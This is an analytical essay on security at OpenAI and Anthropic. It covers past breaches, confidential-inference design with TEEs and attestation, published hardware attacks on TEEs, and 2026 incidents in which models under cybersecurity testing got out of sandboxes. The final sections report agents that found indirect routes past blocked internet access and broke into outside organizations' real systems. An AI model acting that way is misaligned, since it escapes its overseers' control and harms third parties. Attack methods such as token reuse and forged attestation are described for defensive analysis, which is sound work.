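The earliest of these incidents happened before either company's main publications. A hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technologies, and executives told staff about it at a meeting in April 2023. Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that the hacker did take details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI's article on its clusters can't have helped the hacker, because it appeared more than a year later. A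 limit on outbound data wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, because forum posts are tiny.

The phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff also came before the article, in May 2024. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) attributes it to a group probably based in China. The attackers posed as a ChatGPT user with a problem and attached a file called "some problems.zip". Opening the document inside would have shown error messages while a background program gave the attackers control of the computer. OpenAI reported that its security systems blocked the emails.

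To write that email, the attackers needed names, but nothing from the proposals for AI infrastructure that OpenAI had published on May 3. The security company Proofpoint found that the campaign seemed to target fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization. Proofpoint made that connection from public sources, and the attackers could have done the same. For this kind of attack, the list of contributors at the end of OpenAI's later article might be more useful than the architecture the article describes.

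The group also used ChatGPT for research, so OpenAI could see some of its questions. The group asked how to find vulnerable versions of Log4j, a widely used logging program, and asked about specific known flaws. Product names are more useful to an attacker who is looking for flaws this way, especially if version numbers are included. OpenAI's article names products but gives no versions.

Anthropic's best-known leak happened without an intruder. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) reported that in March 2026 the company left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve them. The files were in the system Anthropic used to publish its website, which made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private, and somebody had forgotten to do so. They included a draft announcement of the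 model later released as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the material did not involve its security architecture.

Publishing caused this leak only in the narrow sense that it came from a publishing tool. A default setting can expose far more information than a carefully edited security article. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* concluded that routine failures can make facts about frontier models public, whatever a company has decided to disclose. Days later, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding tool, according to a second article by Nolan (2026).

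In May 2026, attackers tampered with software in npm and PyPI, two public libraries from which programmers download ready-made code. This compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers reached some of the company's internal code repositories and stole a small number of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its core intellectual property. The attack required no knowledge of OpenAI's architecture because it targeted software that many companies use.

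In the most instructive case, researchers at Hacktron AI, a three-person startup, broke into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 under its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) was one of the reports published that September. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, described the steps. OpenAI's public community forum ran on Discourse, a common program for online forums, and the researchers found a flaw in the way it processed certain images. They tried to exploit the flaw with one Claude model and failed. Anthropic released a newer model that evening, and with its help they got into the forum's server.

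They found login tokens there, some of which belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI had misconfigured its single sign-on, the system that lets one login work for several services, so the tokens also worked outside the forum. The researchers used an employee's ChatGPT account to reach OpenAI's main internal code repository, where they could read some files and propose a change. They stopped there, less than 72 hours after they began. The repository held no model weights, and OpenAI described the access as limited. It narrowed what the forum's tokens could do, revoked the affected ones and paid a $6,500 bounty. OpenAI's March 2025 security update listed a maximum of $100,000 for exceptional critical findings.

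Hacktron says it "chained two critical vulnerabilities" (quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI*, 2026). Neither appeared in anything OpenAI had published. The 2024 article says that the company's identity system is built around Entra ID, but a reader couldn't have learned from it that a forum token would open an employee's ChatGPT account. The researchers seem to have learned that by trying the tokens. If OpenAI had published a detailed description of its single sign-on system, an outsider might have spotted the mistake sooner, but there is no way to know whether a well-meaning outsider would have found it before an attacker did.

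None of the reports on these cases mentions an attacker using a developer's description of its own defenses. The dates rule it out for the forum breach, and the two Anthropic leaks involved no attacker. The attacks began with an email, a poisoned code library and a bug in forum software. Ordinary attackers evidently have easier ways into an AI company than studying its research clusters, which counts against the fear that outlines like OpenAI's will lead to many break-ins.

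The public record is weaker evidence about the thieves who worry governments most. It contains only a handful of cases, and none reportedly involved an outsider reaching the weights. A successful theft by a state might never come to light, because groups such as Volt Typhoon can stay hidden for years and, as IAPS notes, most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. The 2023 forum breach became public only in July 2024, when anonymous sources described it to a newspaper.

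We also cannot assume that the defenses held. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below RAND's SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against government hackers with advanced techniques. A state could therefore have stolen weights without leaving any public sign, with or without help from a published design.

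## How confidential inference works and why its design can be public

Confidential inference means running a trained model to answer requests on another company's computers without letting that company read the model's weights or the user's questions. A June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a system for doing this that should stay secure even if an attacker has read the whole design and controls most of the machines. A description of OpenAI's research clusters, by contrast, helps a thief a little, because part of their protection comes from details that outsiders don't know.

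### Three parties who don't trust one another

The *model owner*, usually the company that trained the model, wants to keep the model's weights and architecture (the layout of its calculations) secret. The *user* wants to keep their questions and the model's answers secret. The *service provider*, typically a cloud company, owns the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can't read any of this. Each treats the other two as possible attackers.

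A computer ordinarily needs unencrypted numbers to calculate with. Some techniques can calculate on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for modern AI inference. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a Google system by the security firm NCC Group, says these techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature. Modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation. The weights and the user's question therefore have to be readable somewhere, and confidential inference confines the readable copies to a small, protected part of the machine.

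A system can protect model weights without protecting user data, and vice versa. For example, a developer that cared only about its weights could use the design to run a model in a customer's building without giving the customer a copy.

The paper covers only inference, so its design would not protect the weights from a careless backup elsewhere or from theft during training, when they normally sit unencrypted on the developer's own clusters. For models that need the strongest protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside the same kind of protected hardware or destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready.

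### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The protected part of the machine is a *trusted execution environment*, or TEE. The processor isolates it from everything else and encrypts its memory, so neither the operating system nor the *hypervisor* can read what is inside. The hypervisor is the software a cloud company uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one server. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools that would let an administrator pause a program and look at its data. Intel sells TEEs under the names SGX and TDX, and AMD's current version is SEV-SNP.

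Isolation alone wouldn't help the model owner, who can't tell remotely whether a program is running in a TEE. *Attestation* lets the owner check. When a program starts, the hardware calculates its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the program changes. The hardware then signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key that outsiders can trace to the chip maker. Anyone who knows the approved program's fingerprint can compare the two.

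Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. An approved program that copied the weights to an outside server would still have a valid attestation, so someone has to read the program before it is approved.

### Bringing AI chips inside the boundary

Large models run mostly on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. A TEE on the main processor is of little use if the weights then move to an unprotected accelerator.

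One solution is an accelerator with its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them in its private memory. In the simpler of two arrangements, only the accelerator can get the key, so the main processor passes along data it can't read and needs no TEE. In the other, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own TEE and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

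The alternative is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the main processor's TEE, so that no other program on the machine can use the accelerator. Data then passes between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". The easiest way to set this up is to treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE, but that puts an entire operating system inside the TEE, and any flaw in that system could expose the weights.

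The paper does not cover the connections between accelerators, although developers usually spread a large model over several accelerators. Nvidia's newer chips encrypt these connections as well as the link to the main processor, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Each GPU releases its session keys only after someone has validated the attestations of both the processor and the GPU.

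### Releasing the key step by step

Before the weights leave the model owner, the owner encrypts them with a *data key*. The encrypted files can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. A key management service (KMS) holds a second key, with which the owner encrypts the data key itself. When the model has to run, the data key reaches the TEE like this:

1. The service provider's software starts the approved program in a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
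2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The public key can only encrypt, so anyone may see it. The private key, which decrypts, never leaves the TEE.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the program's fingerprint and the temporary public key. The program sends it to the KMS with the encrypted data key.
4. The KMS checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint belongs to a program the model owner has approved. If either check fails, it refuses.
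5. The KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The paper assumes that an attacker controls the network and the server's operating system. An attacker who records every message gets only encrypted keys. If they put their own public key into the attestation, the signature no longer matches, and if they alter the program, its fingerprint changes. Knowing all six steps in advance doesn't help them get around these protections.

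A user's device can protect a question in a similar way, by checking the TEE's attestation and encrypting the question so that only the program inside can read it. If the provider instead decrypted the question before passing it to the TEE, the TEE would protect only the weights.

A small mistake in the rules can defeat the scheme. When someone finds a flaw in an old version of the program, the owner has to remove that version's fingerprint from the KMS's approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, get the key through the normal approval process and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Encrypted weights are also worth stealing, because a thief can keep them for years in case the key leaks or the encryption fails.

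### Where to keep the key

The KMS decides who gets the weights, so it matters who controls it. The paper compares three places for it:

| Place | Main advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud company's own KMS, in the model owner's account | Easiest to set up, and some already support rules based on attestation | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the account, can get around the rules |
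| A KMS that the model owner builds and runs on its own machine | Someone who controls the cloud account can't edit its rules | The owner has to secure the keys and the connection, and check attestations correctly |
| A KMS inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, especially where a TEE has no permanent storage for keys |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the first weakness with an attacker who has taken over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, works out which key protects them, adds themselves to the key's access policy, and requests decryption from the KMS. This bypasses the TEE, so it can succeed even if the TEE works perfectly.

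Requiring two people to approve every policy change would make this harder, though it wouldn't stop the cloud company itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the KMS offline until someone needs to load the weights. They interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as allowing only a KMS inside the TEE.

The paper doesn't commit Anthropic to any of the three. A thief would want to know which one a developer uses, because that determines whether stealing a cloud administrator's login would be enough.

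### Why the other parties have to read the program

The program in the TEE is a loader that takes in encrypted weights and questions, runs the model and sends out answers. The service provider can reverse-engineer the program's files, so they mustn't contain keys, passwords or anything confidential about the model. All the secrets arrive later, through the key exchange. This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied almost literally, so publishing the program reveals no secrets unless the program has a flaw.

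Hiding the program would also defeat its purpose. The model owner needs to know that the program doesn't leak weights to the provider, and the user needs to know that it doesn't store questions. They can find out only by reading the source code or relying on someone who has. In a *shared-source* arrangement, the model owner and the service provider jointly own the code and both inspect it, while anyone can inspect *open-source* code.

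Before a machine can run source code, though, someone has to convert it into a *binary*, the form a processor can execute, and that person could slip in extra instructions. The attestation contains the binary's fingerprint, so someone who has read only the source can't tell whether the fingerprint belongs to the same program.

A *reproducible build* closes this gap by always producing exactly the same binary from the same source. One party builds the program and publishes the result, and the others build it themselves and compare the binaries. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging, because even a stray timestamp would change the fingerprint. Where this isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or adopt a binary that outsiders have already checked.

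Even a matching build is only as trustworthy as the tools that produced it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk in which researchers showed that tools for building TEE programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The paper also advises developers to include as little outside software as possible in the program.

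Frontier developers may struggle with the requirement that the loader reveal nothing about the model. They probably tune their inference code closely to each model, and a competitor could learn a lot from reading it. A developer could encrypt this code and send it in with the weights, but then nobody else could inspect it, and the fingerprint wouldn't cover it. The open part of the program would have to sandbox the secret part so that it couldn't leak a user's question.

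### What users need to see and what the weights need

If the aim is only to protect weights, it may be enough for the model owner and the service provider to inspect the code under contract, without publishing anything. A developer that runs its own data centers could even inspect the code alone, but outsiders would then have to trust its claim that the system exists.

Users have no such contract. Very few will read the code, but an independent researcher can do it for them if the company publishes the program, preferably with its source, and the fingerprints of all approved versions. The company also needs a *transparency log*, a public record that it can add to but can't rewrite without being detected. Without one, it could show researchers a trustworthy program and send one chosen user to a server running a different one.

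Neither purpose requires a company to say where its machines are, who administers the KMS or what sets off an alarm. A developer can publish every line of the program in the TEE and keep everything around it secret.

### Four systems in use

Apple, Google, Meta and the AI developer Cohere all run systems of this kind, mainly to protect users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles demanding requests from Apple's AI features. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the system of the same name does similar work for Pixel phones, such as summarizing recordings. Meta built Private Processing to let WhatsApp users have an AI model summarize encrypted messages. AI CERTs reports that Meta extended it to its Muse Spark model in May 2026. Cohere sells its version, Model Vault Encrypted, to customers who want a dedicated server.

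All four companies make strong promises. In Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the company wrote that users and researchers "must be able to audit the behavior" of the system. What outsiders can actually inspect varies a lot:

| System | Open to outsiders | What they still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The software of each release, which they can run on a Mac; source code for some security components | The rest of the source code; Apple's hardware |
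| Google Private AI Compute (November 2025) | Fingerprints of the server programs; source code for the secure connection; an audit summary | Most of the source code; Google's own AI chips and central authorization system |
| Meta Private Processing | A transparency log; two audit reports | That the binaries match the source code, because the builds aren't fully reproducible |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Source code and reproducible builds | Closed firmware from chip makers and the cloud platform |

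Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published in October 2024, gives outsiders the most to experiment with. Researchers can download each release, run it in a virtual machine, and modify it to test how it behaves. Apple also offered them up to $1 million for remotely running their own code on the system, and $250,000 for remotely accessing a user's request. The top reward is ten times the maximum OpenAI listed for its bug bounty in March 2025.

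Google published much less when it launched its system a year later. A fingerprint in a public ledger commits Google to a particular program, but nobody can tell from the fingerprint what the program does. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised that later releases would let experts inspect the attestations and that it would add the system to its bug bounty program.

Google also wrote that users' data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google", but its auditors made a narrower claim. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 working days on the project, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system strongly protects users against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose data. For example, it could have its central authorization system approve a modified server. The auditors thought this was unavoidable because whoever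 designs the chips can always build in a way to extract data.

Meta has published the most about its own mistakes. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings across two audits, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Eight of the Trail of Bits findings were serious enough to defeat the system's privacy guarantees. Meta also has outside companies run parts of the system. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps the transparency log, and Fastly relays messages so that Meta doesn't see who sent them.

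Cohere comes closest to the openness that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, anyone can read the source code of the software in its TEEs and reproduce the build. Cohere also lists what remains exposed, including the timing and size of messages. It doesn't mention a completed audit or a bounty, so it isn't clear how many people have checked the code or the build.

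The startup Confident Security has gone further and published a whole system, OpenPCC, for others to use. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents it as an open standard with free source code. The company sells a service based on OpenPCC, so it has a commercial reason to promote the design.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have launched an equivalent for its users as of December 2026. Anthropic's work on verifying inference is still a prototype. In late 2025, while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million user chats, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI couldn't read them.

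One obstacle may be that both companies monitor their models for misuse, and a system that hides users' questions from its operator also hides the dangerous ones. Google partly addresses this by running its automatic safety filter inside a TEE, but that doesn't help when a company wants a person to review a suspicious conversation.

Either company could already be using TEEs to protect its weights. At most two parties would need to inspect the code, so outsiders might never hear about it. The 2025 paper is only a reference design, so it isn't evidence either way.

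### Attacks on the hardware

Every party in confidential inference has to trust the chip maker, although Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) announced the paper by describing services in which "no party needs to trust another with their confidential information". Researchers have also broken the leading TEEs repeatedly since the paper came out.

Four of the attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and the memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM in September 2025, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* described WireTap at about the same time. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarized TEE.fail, which extended the method to the newer DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a device that works on DDR5 at full speed.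 Earlier devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

Other attacks need no special hardware. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can interfere with the way an AMD processor sets up its memory protections. *SKYFALL* describes how highly privileged software can recover data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor.

| Attack | What it broke | What the attacker needs | Cost of the hardware |
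| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX attestation | Physical access | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX attestation; secrets in AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the server | Low, according to its inventors |
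| Mior | AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation | Control of the hypervisor | None |
| SKYFALL | Secrets in AMD SEV-SNP | Privileged software on the server | None |

The physical attacks exploit a compromise that chip makers made to protect more memory. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers could protect 512 megabytes, and the server versions raised this to a terabyte by using simpler encryption. This encryption always gives the same result for the same data in the same memory location, so someone watching the memory can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The processor also can't check whether the data it reads is current, so DDRop can make it accept an old version. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend toward TEEs that give up resistance to physical attack in order to slow computers down very little.

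Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research "does not change" that position. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates, and that Intel can't repair its memory encryption with a software update. However, AMD assigned SKYFALL an entry in the public catalog of security flaws.

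The chip makers are partly right, since data centers have guards and locked doors, but customers often buy TEEs because they don't want to rely on whoever runs the building. According to SecurityWeek, the discoverers of Battering RAM thought rogue cloud employees, data center technicians and law enforcement were among those who could carry it out. Someone could also tamper with memory modules before they reach the data center.

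For model weights, the worst result is a forged attestation. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them make any computer appear to be running an approved program in a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running an AI model with no protection. A KMS that followed the six steps above would have sent such a machine the key to the weights.

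If the KMS accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief can buy one, extract its signing key at home and forge the attestation without entering the developer's data center. A developer can prevent this by having the KMS accept only the processors it has installed, so that an attacker would have to open one of the developer's own servers. Chuang and colleagues recommend this restriction, and Meta had to add controls of this kind after its audit.

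The software attacks are more worrying for a model on rented machines because they require control of the hypervisor, which a malicious cloud administrator would have. They also expose a gap in Google's audit, which excluded the platform built on SEV-SNP even though some of Google's servers rely on SEV-SNP. NCC Group's favorable conclusion therefore provides little assurance about the part that Mior and SKYFALL broke.

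RAND wants TEEs at SL4 and SL5 to withstand physical attack, but Intel and AMD don't promise that theirs will. A developer using their chips would have to rely on guards, cameras and tamper-resistant cabinets for that protection, and nobody can tell from published source code whether those work.

### Did openness help to find the flaws?

Reviewers with private access found the best-documented mistakes in a deployed system. Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch, and the firm spent 12 weeks on it, according to its report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025).

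*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains several of the mistakes. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the program's fingerprint, so a malicious insider could have used them to load their own code and the attestation would still have looked valid. The attestations also had no date or other evidence that they were recent. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have reused its attestation indefinitely and collected messages on a fake server.

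Meta fixed both problems. It resolved 16 of the 28 findings fully and four partly, and gave reasons for not fixing the other eight, which were all minor. The auditors called these "subtle flaws that other TEE deployments are likely to replicate". Publishing them may therefore have helped other companies, although publication played no part in finding them.

A later discovery provides stronger support for openness. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a common method for combining attestation with an encrypted internet connection. His team found that an attacker could show a user a genuine server's attestation while diverting the user's data to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented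 the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system, which had already been audited twice. It was in the protocol rather than in Meta's own code, and outsiders can study a protocol without anyone's permission.

The hardware flaws are a mixed case, because researchers found them in products whose internal designs are largely secret. The TEE.fail team had to work out how Intel's processors distribute data among memory modules. Secrecy slowed them but didn't stop them, since anyone can buy a server and experiment on it in private. That makes a TEE more like the RSA cipher in Swire's comparison than like OpenAI's research clusters.

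Publishing the attacks also changed how people use TEEs, even where the chip makers wouldn't change their products. Chuang and colleagues observed that after they disclosed TEE.fail, some operators began checking that a machine was in a secure data center before trusting its attestation.

None of these discoveries seems to have come from reading the Anthropic and Pattern Labs paper, which listed hardware flaws and physical access among the risks in June 2025, three months before Battering RAM. A careful reader could find an error in the paper's reasoning about keys or builds, but would need working code to find a mistake like the ones in Meta's system. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an inference system for outsiders to test.

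## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed after models left their test environments in 2026

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer runs its systems the way it has described them. A public failure gives them a chance, because the company then has to explain which controls it had and why they failed. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. Three days later it promised a technical report "for everyone", as Forlini reported, and it published one on August 26. Anthropic reviewed its own tests, found three incidents and disclosed them on July 30.

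### Why blocking direct internet access was not enough

In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that its research environment allowed outbound traffic only to approved destinations. The workloads (computing jobs) in the July 2026 incident had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded in its technical report that this restriction "proved insufficient". The workloads could reach shared services and other systems with wider access than their own.

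An allowlist limits which destinations a workload can contact, but not what those destinations can contact. If one of them is an internal service with its own internet connection, anyone who takes control of that service can reach the internet through it, however short the allowlist is.

OpenAI changed how it treats private links for the same reason. In 2024, it used them to keep its allowlist short, since traffic on a private link doesn't need a route to the internet. In 2026, it listed them among the indirect paths it was limiting, because the system at the other end may have its own connections.

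On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found an indirect route. So a control that OpenAI had described in a 2024 article was apparently still in use two years later and worked as described. OpenAI doesn't say whether the article covered this environment.

### The architecture of August 2026

OpenAI based its new design on the assumption that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine, possibly through a previously unknown flaw.

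| Purpose | June 2024 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit outbound traffic | Deny by default, with an allowlist | A tighter allowlist; high-risk workloads may not reach the internet indirectly either |
| Contain untrusted code | gVisor for some higher-risk tasks | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted model code |
| Isolate the network | Network policies and private links | Two independent layers, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster |
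| Harden supporting services | Not discussed as a possible way out | Isolate, restrict or replace services that these workloads can reach |
| Test the controls | Internal and external red teams | The same, plus automated testing with OpenAI's own models |

High-risk workloads can still get some internet material, but only through a service that stores copies of it. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages in cases OpenAI approves. The new design therefore keeps a shared service with internet access, the kind of component that mattered in July, and the design's security depends heavily on how well OpenAI has protected that service.

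A virtual machine gives untrusted code its own operating system. Code that takes over that system still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the server underneath.

OpenAI put one set of network isolation controls in the sandbox and the other in the cluster's infrastructure. It also added controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundaries. Two layers of isolation are much better than one only if a single flaw can't defeat both. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 10% chance of having an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, both layers fail 1% of the time. If the layers share a component that accounts for four of those ten percentage points, both fail more than 4% of the time.

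Some of the changes OpenAI described were unfinished when it published them. Under the heading "Changes made", the company wrote that it "is developing" tools for automated testing and for halting evaluations across the company. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had reconfigured its environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services. Eight days later, it wrote that such services "are being isolated, restricted, or replaced". Both statements can be true if the work was partly done, but readers can't tell how much remained.

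### What the repairs cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many other workloads had to wait for engineers to move them to the new environments, and safety and alignment work went first. OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference in early August that testing had also slowed, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release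 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. A pause in training is better evidence of real work than a description of a new architecture, because it is expensive and many employees would know if it hadn't happened. But OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay went into repairs. In an earlier August statement, it had said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development that had no part in the incident, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

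### What a reader of the 2024 article could not have known

The 2024 article described a single default for outbound traffic and acknowledged exceptions to the rules, but didn't say which workloads had them. By 2026, at least, the network rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. OpenAI intended some jobs to run without internet access, while others needed limited browsing or had to install software.

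The article also did not list the internal services that workloads shared, or what each service could reach. Readers would have needed this list to judge how well the allowlist worked, but it would also have helped a thief, so OpenAI had a good reason to leave it out.

OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox that failed in July, so knowing about those tests wouldn't have been enough to tell whether the sandbox would hold. The company also says it hadn't extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal evaluations, partly because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

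The July 2026 incident does not make the 2024 article false. OpenAI called the article a snapshot and expected the security features to change. The article was mainly about protecting weights and other secrets from theft, while the incident involved models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI says its controls before the incident balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Because intruders often misuse trusted services, a careful reader in 2024 might have asked what the approved destinations could reach, but could not have found the answer. OpenAI's phrase "deny by default" did not rule out every route from the environment to the internet.

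### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model got into an outside organization's real systems. Three organizations were affected, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

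The models didn't have to break out of anything, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no access. The two companies had written the confidential inference paper together, and in that design each party verifies what the other is running. For these tests, neither had checked carefully enough to find the open connection.

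On August 31, Anthropic wrote that its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". That may well be right, but the company also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. Its wider security effort that year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic's ASL-3 report was about protecting model weights inside the company, so even someone who had confirmed every sentence of it would have learned nothing about the contractor's environment where this failure happened.

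Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until the testers had adopted new rules, which it now follows itself:

- Run each test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it.
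- Write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
- Watch each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

Anthropic also moved its own high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It found that models had used misconfigurations in its sandboxes but had not compromised outside systems through them.

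Much of the other work described in the August post began in April, before any of the disclosures. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, retired some shared internal services and configured its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

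That last change suggests that at least some of Anthropic's clusters didn't block traffic by default before 2026. The ASL-3 report of 2025 had described a different control, limits on the volume of outgoing data. Anthropic's clusters therefore probably didn't all work like the ones OpenAI had described in 2024.

### Anthropic's training delay in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay was meant to strengthen security and improve alignment, which means getting the model to behave as intended. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

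ABC News and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, both report that Anthropic delayed pretraining. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. It seems to have combined the pretraining delay with Amodei's separate statement about pushing back some launches until Anthropic had improved its filters against misuse.

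Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9% that day. The announcement was also part of a political argument. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented his essay as the second part of a September essay that called for slower AI development.

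He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Neither ABC News nor CyberScoop reports which security projects Anthropic has to finish by then. Without a list, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company met its own standard before it resumed training.

### What other developers learn from a failure

Anthropic's July review is the clearest case here of one developer's disclosure changing what another did. OpenAI's brief announcement that models had escaped from a supposedly sealed test was enough to prompt the review, which uncovered three incidents. The review began almost five weeks before OpenAI published its technical report.

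Anthropic later used the details OpenAI had published to build simulated versions of the incident and test its own models in them. It also wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had made clear that Anthropic should harden the sandbox itself. Anthropic's own incidents, which involved an open connection, hadn't exposed this problem.

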